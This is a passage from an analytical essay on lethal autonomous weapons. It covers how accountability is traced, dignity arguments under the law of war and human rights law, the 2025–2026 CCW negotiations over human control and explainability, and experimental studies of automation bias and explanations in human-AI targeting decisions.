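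Good records can narrow this gap by showing what kind of failure occurred. If the classifier performed as its makers said it would, investigators would look at the commander who sent it into heavy traffic, or at the testers if its true error rate was 10% because nobody had tested it on farm trucks. But the weapon's log can't show which area the commander should have chosen. That requires records of human decisions, such as what the scouts reported, how many civilian vehicles the staff expected and who approved the launch. An inquiry that looks no further than the pipe would make a foreseeable result of the commander's choice look like a technical fault.

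An explanation after the fact doesn't create responsibility that wasn't there before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require little more than having caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Learning about the pipe in July doesn't mean the commander knew about it in June. But a commander who knew the error rates and the traffic beforehand, and launched anyway, can't claim to be surprised by four burning civilian vehicles. So understanding a weapon beforehand helps a commander control it, but also makes it harder to escape blame for using it badly.

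Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only to find someone to blame afterward. Prevention is especially important because, as the Observer Research Foundation's *Managing Expectations* warns, some faults in military AI appear only in the system's output, when the damage may already be irreversible.

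An army could also use explanations to put the blame in the wrong place. It might give a junior operator a screen that explains every selection, and two seconds to object. If the weapon then hits the truck, the record will show that she had the relevant information and did nothing, so there will appear to be no accountability gap. But if she couldn't have read the screen and acted on it in time, she was in much the same position as the engineer who watched the bus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves him unable to do what he should. He may be to blame if he could have checked the system beforehand but didn't. If he was not at fault, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained it. By the same reasoning, the operator's superiors should answer for the strike on the truck if they gave her a task that nobody could have done.

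## What law and states' agreed texts say

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anyone who thinks the law already forbids them on grounds of dignity has to rely on rules that states wrote for prisoners, policing or older weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has drafted several versions of a text on them. These drafts show how much human control over the weapons, and how much understanding of them, governments with very different armies will accept in writing.

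### Dignity in the law of war

The 1949 Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity, in particular humiliating and degrading treatment". This ban protects people who take no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or capture. A 1977 protocol contains a similar ban for people in the power of a party to the conflict. Guards who parade a prisoner naked break these rules. Using a munition to kill a sentry doesn't seem to break them, because he is armed, on duty and in nobody's power.

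States have never treated shelling soldiers as an outrage upon their dignity, even though a man under shellfire can neither fight it nor surrender to it. This counts against the reply that a man underneath a circling munition is in its power because he can't fight it or surrender to it.

The law limits how soldiers may kill or injure each other, even when the target is lawful. A soldier may shoot an enemy dead but may not use a laser designed to blind him permanently, because a 1995 protocol to the CCW forbids it. But the general rule forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so it concerns the injury and not the choice of target. The laser ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely, but they had to write a new rule to do so.

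Unlike the rule on outrages, the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, covers the sentry. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that states were working on that December, protects "the civilian population and the combatants". Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover. Others use it to choose between two interpretations of an unclear rule, and a few think a weapon can be illegal simply because it offends against humanity or public conscience.

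In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court didn't conclude that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every case. If the clause couldn't settle that question, it probably can't outlaw a drone that kills one sentry.

### The right to life

Human rights law relies on dignity more explicitly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives its rights from the "inherent dignity of the human person", and its Article 6 forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. But in the same 1996 opinion, the court held that in war the law of armed conflict determines what counts as arbitrary. So a killing that complies with that law would normally not violate the right to life.

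In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states shouldn't develop or use them, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on states that want the weapons but doesn't ban them. The committee also accepted that force that complies with IHL is generally not arbitrary. Its comments are influential but don't bind states.

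The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights went further in its 2015 general comment on the right to life, where it said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. This is probably the clearest official statement that human rights law requires such control, although it too is only an interpretation, and of a single regional charter.

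*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, starts from the rule that lethal force is arbitrary unless it is necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. It argues that machines can't reliably judge whether force meets these conditions, because this often depends on reading a person's intentions from small cues. It adds that a machine can't appreciate the value of the life it takes and reduces its target to data, which offends against the dignity on which all other rights rest. The weapons may also threaten privacy, equal treatment, the right to a remedy and freedom of assembly, since people may stay away from a protest if armed machines are watching it.

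This case is much stronger for policing than for war. A police officer may kill only as a last resort, and an officer at a roadblock can see that a driver is panicking and shout at him to stop. A soldier doesn't have to show that shooting a sentry was a last resort. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once developed, may end up with police forces, where their use would probably violate human rights law. The right to life therefore gives states a good reason to keep these weapons away from their police. It gives them a reason to keep the weapons out of war only if they would otherwise spread from armies to police forces, or if one rejects the court's view of what "arbitrary" means in war.

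### The hijacked airliner

The German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 15 February 2006 on hijacked airliners is probably the closest a court has come to the dignity arguments. After the attacks of September 2001, parliament had passed a law that let the defence minister have an airliner shot down, but only if hijackers were going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The court struck the law down because the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and because killing the passengers and crew would violate their right to life together with their dignity.

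The court reasoned that the state would be using these people's deaths to save others, and so treating them as things without rights of their own. It rejected the arguments that they would soon die anyway, that people who board an aircraft accept the risk, and that the passengers had become part of the hijackers' weapon. It also pointed out that the minister would have to decide very quickly, on information that might be wrong or out of date. But it found that shooting down an aircraft with only hijackers on board wouldn't violate their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for an attack they had chosen to make.

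Heyns takes the ruling as support for his view, but it supports him less than it seems to. A minister would have given the order, and could have thought about the passengers and answered to parliament afterwards. The law was invalid even though a human had complete control over the decision, so the state would have violated the passengers' dignity by the use it made of their deaths, not by leaving out a human decision. The sentry also resembles the hijackers more than the passengers because he is taking part in the fighting, though he may be a conscript who did not choose to fight.

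The reasoning is also hard to extend to war. The court was considering an emergency short of war, and it left open what people might owe a state threatened with destruction. If the ruling applied in war, a pilot couldn't bomb an ammunition depot with a civilian cleaner inside, although the proportionality rule would normally allow it. Some people would welcome that result, but it would rule out much bombing by humans as well.

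The court's worry about irreversible decisions based on unreliable information applies better to autonomous weapons. It supports Heyns's complaint about commanders who decide too early, and it is much stronger for a munition that searches for six hours than for one that searches for ten minutes.

### From eleven principles to a consensus report

The CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans stay responsible because accountability can't pass to a machine, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. In the introduction to the principles, the states acknowledge that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work, but the principles don't mention dignity or require anyone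 to be able to explain the weapon.

Later drafts were more specific. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version from November 2024 that would have prohibited states from employing LAWS "without context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 this had become a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, followed by measures that states "should" take. These were:

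- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission without human intervention, including changes through machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
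- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

This comes close to the bounded-attack rule. Nobody has to approve individual targets, and because of the "and/or", nobody has to be able to call the weapon off as long as it can eventually destroy itself. A text like this can't satisfy someone who thinks dignity requires a person who can spare the sentry.

Another clause prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A commander might foresee exactly which farm trucks a weapon would hit but have no way to prevent it. The clause would forbid that attack, however well the commander could explain the weapon, because the commander could not limit its effects.

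The same draft addresses understanding in two other places, both in softer language. "In addition to their legal obligations", states should use testing and training to make sure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can do and where it fails. They should also provide understandable interfaces, to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the testing and training measures to be binding, so in *Box IV* (2026) it asked for the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" to be deleted. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) described users' "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful human control, though one among several.

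The demand for explanation was strongest in the chair's draft report. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated it on 7 July 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). As the ICRC describes it, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because, together with the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, it would implement the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

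A negotiator who accepted Wood's argument that soldiers need predictability more than explanations could have given up traceability and explainability and fought for predictability and reliability, but all four terms were dropped together. Some delegations had objected that they weren't agreed terms in international humanitarian law and that states interpreted them differently. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair still hoped to save them by spelling out what they meant. He had also made a smaller change, reasoning that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, but a state can ensure that the weapon *can be* understood.

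The states adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is officially dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch reports that the last revisions removed all four terms, the reference to ethical considerations, and the references to design and development. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting a week later that the report still requires that it be possible to understand the use of LAWS and their anticipated effects in different circumstances.

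| | 2019 principles | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human-machine interaction | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Understanding | No requirement | Commanders and operators understand capabilities, limits and effects | Adds predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Use and effects can be understood; no mention of the four terms |
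| Ethics | Ethical perspectives guide the group's work | Due regard for ethical considerations | Still refers to ethical considerations | No reference |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only (Human Rights Watch), or international law applicable in armed conflict (the chair) |

Only a weak version of prior understanding remains, because the person who launches a weapon that can be understood may still not understand it. But the understanding now concerns the weapon's use and effects rather than how it functions, and a commander most needs to know about its effects.

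The difference between the two descriptions in the table's last row could matter for dignity. Arguments from the right to life may have a basis in the report if it refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, but not if it refers only to IHL. Norway's delegation said during the debate that it would read a reference to international law applicable in armed conflict to include human rights law, so far as that law applies in war.

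News reports describe how the cuts came about. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours in closed session, with around ten lawyers on each side. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), citing the same newspaper, adds that the UN cameras were off, civil society observers had left, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

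According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. The nearest clause in the December text was weaker than the individual-target rule that IANS seems to describe. It called for a human to assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, which a commander could have done once, before launch, for every strike that followed. If IANS meant this clause, the negotiators lost less than the headline suggests.

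### What "control and human judgement" means

Belgium reminded the meeting that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for states that had originally wanted "meaningful human control". The chair then proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement", and the final report uses that wording. "Human" now describes the judgement but not obviously the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a warning from Pakistan's delegation that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the delegates to attach "human" to both words.

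Israel welcomed the reversal because the older phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The UK argued that people are only one of the means an army uses to control its weapons. In the UK's view, humans must judge what the law requires, and measures of control then carry out that judgement.

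The British argument makes sense, because a fence around a minefield helps control the mines' effects and a fence isn't human. Pakistan's reply is also sensible, because somebody has to decide where the fence goes. The disagreement has practical consequences for what a person must still be able to do after launching a weapon.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would amount to constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a human has seconds to react. Finland added that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway, which broadly supported Ireland, denied that the proposal required constant control. It argued that if the law requires a new judgement at some moment, people must be able to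 apply that judgement then. Its example was the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which may require a commander to reconsider when circumstances change.

The chair's compromise allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects that the use will be lawful. Israel thought this was too demanding because it might require a human determination for every use. Norway and Pakistan thought it was too weak because a commander could satisfy it by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon went on to do. Pakistan distinguished care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is what the person is able to do. No other state in the debate explained as clearly why knowing about a weapon isn't the same as controlling it.

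The ICRC took a middle position. It argued that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them, but doesn't necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. A commander who sends a Harpy into an area that scouts have just surveyed may meet this standard even without being able to contact the munition again. The standard usefully treats old and new weapons alike, but it does little for the dignity arguments. The sentry's death is the effect the commander wanted, and the commander can fully control the weapon's effects without anyone having considered whether the sentry should die.

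The United States distinguished measures that IHL always requires from those that depend on what is feasible. It put a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm in the first group, and the ability to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack in the second. On one point, the US delegation considered the chair's draft too weak. The draft asked that those responsible *can* limit a weapon's effects, but the delegation said they must actually do so where the law requires it.

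China said human control should be a core element and preferred the original order of the words, but it disliked naming limits on duration and area. Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly", fearing that programming before a mission would count as control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should choose its forms themselves. It also said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

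According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its interpretation of the report before it was adopted. Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, and that "must" only reflects obligations each state already has. Norway and Turkey could therefore accept the same phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states reached this consensus. The consensus is good evidence of the minimum that governments will accept, but poor evidence of what most of them think dignity or the law requires.

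### The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC had hoped for two additions that would go beyond existing law. The first, the no-people rule, would prohibit LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Its wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The second would allow LAWS to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

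It justified the second restriction with the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to move troops, which makes the bus a lawful target for a while. If the bus has gone back to carrying passengers by the time the weapon finds it, the weapon will kill civilians. A tank's status doesn't change in this way. The December text had limited LAWS to attacking military objects, but the July draft dropped that limit, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

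For the first restriction, the working paper relies mainly on the law. It says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A better machine might weaken that argument, but the dignity arguments would remain. Still, a state can accept the ICRC's reasoning without taking a view on what a machine's choice does to the sentry's worth. The proposal would leave the tank driver unprotected, as would the no-people rule as first stated.

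### The American directive

The US position in Geneva follows its domestic rules fairly closely. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require "human control" of them. Senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Exceptions to the review include weapons supervised by operators that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

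The directive also covers traceability and reliability through the Pentagon's AI principles, so the United States helped remove from the Geneva text two terms that its own policy contains. The two positions are consistent, because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes and may not want other states to hold it to the same words. The deletions seem to reflect which promises states will make to each other more than what their engineers consider important.

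The definitions are also similar. As he prepared the final text, the chair recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group identified by the people conducting the attack, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it chooses targets within that category, it still counts as a LAWS. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. The chair added that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for.

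It is unclear how long the 2023 version will last. According to 谭, the government hadn't published the revision that the June memorandum ordered by late September. American targeting doctrine had already changed in April. NDTV reports that the revised doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply them.

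### The vote, the new mandate and the Holy See

More states have backed treaty negotiations in the General Assembly than in Geneva. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states behind that call, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In Geneva a month earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The committee decides by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

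Lawyers who take the ambitious view of the Martens clause may cite the October vote as evidence of public conscience. The vote is relevant, but governments vote for many reasons, and a state with no prospect of building these weapons gives up little by opposing them.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the morning of 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The United States didn't support binding rules either.

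The conference also asked the GGE, in its two-year mandate, to recommend whether the new instrument should be binding. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the states settled on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

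The Holy See, a party to the CCW, defends the requirement of human control in more openly moral terms than the negotiated texts do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls autonomous weapons a grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It repeats Pope Francis's demand for a ban on their use, starting with greater human control, and his statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

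The note's account of dignity also differs from the one Pop tested. The note says that people have dignity because God created them in his image, and that their worth doesn't depend on their abilities or achievements, so Pop's objection about lost autonomy doesn't affect it. But this account alone doesn't explain why a machine's choice offends against that worth when a rifleman's may not, and for that the note relies on the argument about judgement. A government that doesn't share the note's theology could accept that argument, but would need its own reasons for thinking that each person's death calls for a human judgement.

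## Experiments on operators, automated advice and explanations

A treaty can't ensure that operators exercise the human judgement it requires. The states negotiating in Geneva recognise this, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that the states' draft of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An operator with this bias might approve a strike on a vehicle because the software flagged it, even though the screen plainly shows a farm truck. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. An averse operator might ignore a correct warning that the vehicle is civilian.

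### Missiles and aircraft

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked how much the software should help an operator choose which missile to send at a new target. They tested 64 undergraduates who had passed a quiz after about 90 minutes of training. Each student made one choice from a printed table of available missiles, and another from a table that also ranked the three possible choices. For half of the students, the software's recommendation was wrong because it couldn't take a piece of intelligence into account.

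The students decided faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. The ranking made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This is fairly weak evidence of bias, because the students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to take into account, which may have made their task harder anyway. Cummings and Guerlain say the result doesn't establish cause and effect, but they were worried enough to drop the ranking from the next prototype. The software would list every missile that could reach the target, and the operator would choose.

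*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are in a hurry. The planners consulted it significantly more often under time pressure, but their way of solving the problem didn't change significantly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the timed rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice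 was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that novices distrust AI, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. But a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing, and it is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser.

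Kahn and colleagues instead measured how often people switched to the AI's advice when it was wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched in an estimated 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the civilians in 18%. Someone whose first answer was wrong couldn't be misled in this way, so the rates must have been higher among those who started out right.

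The cadets also switched more often when they heard that the developers had tested the adviser extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when they heard that testing was unfinished (4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. This suggests that some prior understanding can improve how people use advice, even if they know nothing about how the system works internally.

It is unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. The cadets had volunteered for a little course credit, took the survey three years after the civilians, and scored 77% in practice, compared with the civilians' 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who followed it. Military training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it.

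They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. However, the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Many of them had probably answered correctly the first time and had nothing to change.

### Reversing a decision to kill

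Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more explicit in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants to imagine directing a drone, and showed them pictures of a devastated area and of children who might die if they made a mistake. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each one marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

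The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It couldn't process the images, and its program made it disagree with the participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
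| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identified correctly before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identified correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's body and manner made little difference. The students were as likely to defer to a projection on a wall as to a life-sized machine. Online, people reversed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements even when the adviser was a plain device that displayed its opinion in a text box. They were more likely to defer if they considered the robot intelligent, which suggests they trusted its competence and weren't just being polite.

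These results don't show that people ignored evidence in front of them. The symbol had vanished, so participants couldn't check their memory, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. They were only about 55% confident on average before hearing the robot. Someone this unsure who believes the robot is good at the task has a reason to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues also didn't include a human adviser, so we can't tell whether people would have deferred less to a person who disagreed at random.

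Participants resisted the machine's advice to kill more than its advice to spare, which is relevant to the argument about mercy. They were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the people as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies. If real operators behaved the same way, a human veto would prevent more wrongful attacks than the overall figures suggest. But choices in a simulation have no real consequences, and soldiers who believe that a missed enemy will kill their friends may resist advice to spare more than advice to kill.

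### Soldiers who distrust the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent study of military personnel, found strong evidence of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. For the study, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, researchers built a replica of an AI system that militaries use in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the aversion was especially evident when a strike threatened a lot of collateral damage, and adding explanations reduced it.

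One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the software did. He complains that people often assert, without evidence, that automation bias affects targeting.

This complaint is fair, and the study is a better guide to soldiers than an experiment with undergraduates and a talking robot. But an officer who distrusts software can still accept a colleague's report too easily. Distrust of the machine protects civilians only if the officer looks for better evidence or holds fire, rather than relying on a human source who is just as likely to be wrong.

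The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues' participants weighed the robot's opinion against their own fading memory, whereas the Israeli soldiers, in the comparison described above, responded to either a machine or a human source. A person might prefer a machine's opinion to a guess but prefer a trained analyst's opinion to the machine's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar pattern in civilian research. Automation bias was common when paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. It was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work.

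### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

If explanations make soldiers less averse to a targeting system, whether that is an improvement depends on which suggestions they become more willing to accept.

Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, 90 on genuine targets and ten on mistaken ones. Without explanations, an operator approves 70% of the genuine strikes and 50% of the mistaken ones. Explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points, to 80% and 60%.

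| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets approved | 63 | 72 |
| Mistaken strikes approved | 5 | 6 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 68 | 76 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how explanations could reduce aversion and improve overall accuracy while leading to more wrongful attacks. Researchers have to count approvals of wrong advice separately to find out whether explanations give the operator more control over mistakes.

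In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People performed better with the system's help, but adding explanations improved their performance no more than just showing how confident the system was.

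*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some participants could see exactly how the model worked, including how much each feature added to the price. When the model used only a few features, these participants were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment. But participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

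This is a counterexample to the idea that understanding a system is enough to control it. The participants understood the model better and could reject any of its estimates, but they corrected fewer of its serious errors. This doesn't mean ignorance is better, since they might have done well if they had studied the model beforehand and seen only the apartment and the estimate while deciding. A soldier could likewise learn in training that a classifier confuses pipes with gun barrels, without reading a full explanation of its output during an attack.

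Other experiments have found explanations that do help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), asked people to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI system. On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also marked its proposed route. Following a marked route is much easier than solving a hard maze. On easy mazes the route made little difference, because people could find the exit almost as quickly by themselves.

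Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalised this point in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argued that explanations help a person working with an AI system make better decisions than either would alone only if the explanations make the answer easier to check. A label reading "gun barrel here" on a live picture may pass this test, since the operator can look at that part of the vehicle and see if it is only a pipe. A list of numerical weights doesn't pass, even if it describes the classifier more completely. A label reading "known militant" doesn't pass either if the operator can't see the intelligence behind it.

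Checking also takes time and knowledge. An operator with two seconds may not be able to look at the pipe, and someone who has never seen a tank up close may not recognise that the pipe isn't a gun. But expertise isn't always enough. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time by themselves. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI system reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

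Some of the clinicians also saw coloured maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the system. These maps often highlighted irrelevant features, which should have exposed the bias, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The small difference from the result without maps may have been due to chance. To benefit from the maps, clinicians had to know that an odd map was a reason to distrust the diagnosis. Similarly, a supervisor who sees that a classifier has highlighted the sand around a truck may not realise that it is making the same mistake as the program that recognised wolves by the snow.

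Designers can also try to make people think before they defer. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which Zana Buçinca and her co-authors reduced overreliance by, for instance, making people deliberate before they saw the AI's advice or showing the advice only on request. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Reconsidering also helps only if people can still examine the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still gave way when it disagreed.

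Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research that the best methods get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. They say that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. So adding an explanation screen doesn't necessarily give operators more control. To show that it does, an army needs to show that operators reject more wrong targets with the screen on than with it off.

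### Whether the explanations are true

An explanation can help an operator make the right decision even if it is false. Suppose the software labels a tank's gun barrel to explain its classification, but the classifier was responding to tracks in the sand. The operator sees the barrel, correctly confirms that the target is a tank, and approves the strike. But she can't tell from the explanation that the system might also select a tractor that leaves similar tracks, and the explanation will mislead any investigators who later ask why the system selected the tank.

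People often give false explanations of their own behaviour without lying. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead give reasons that seem plausible.

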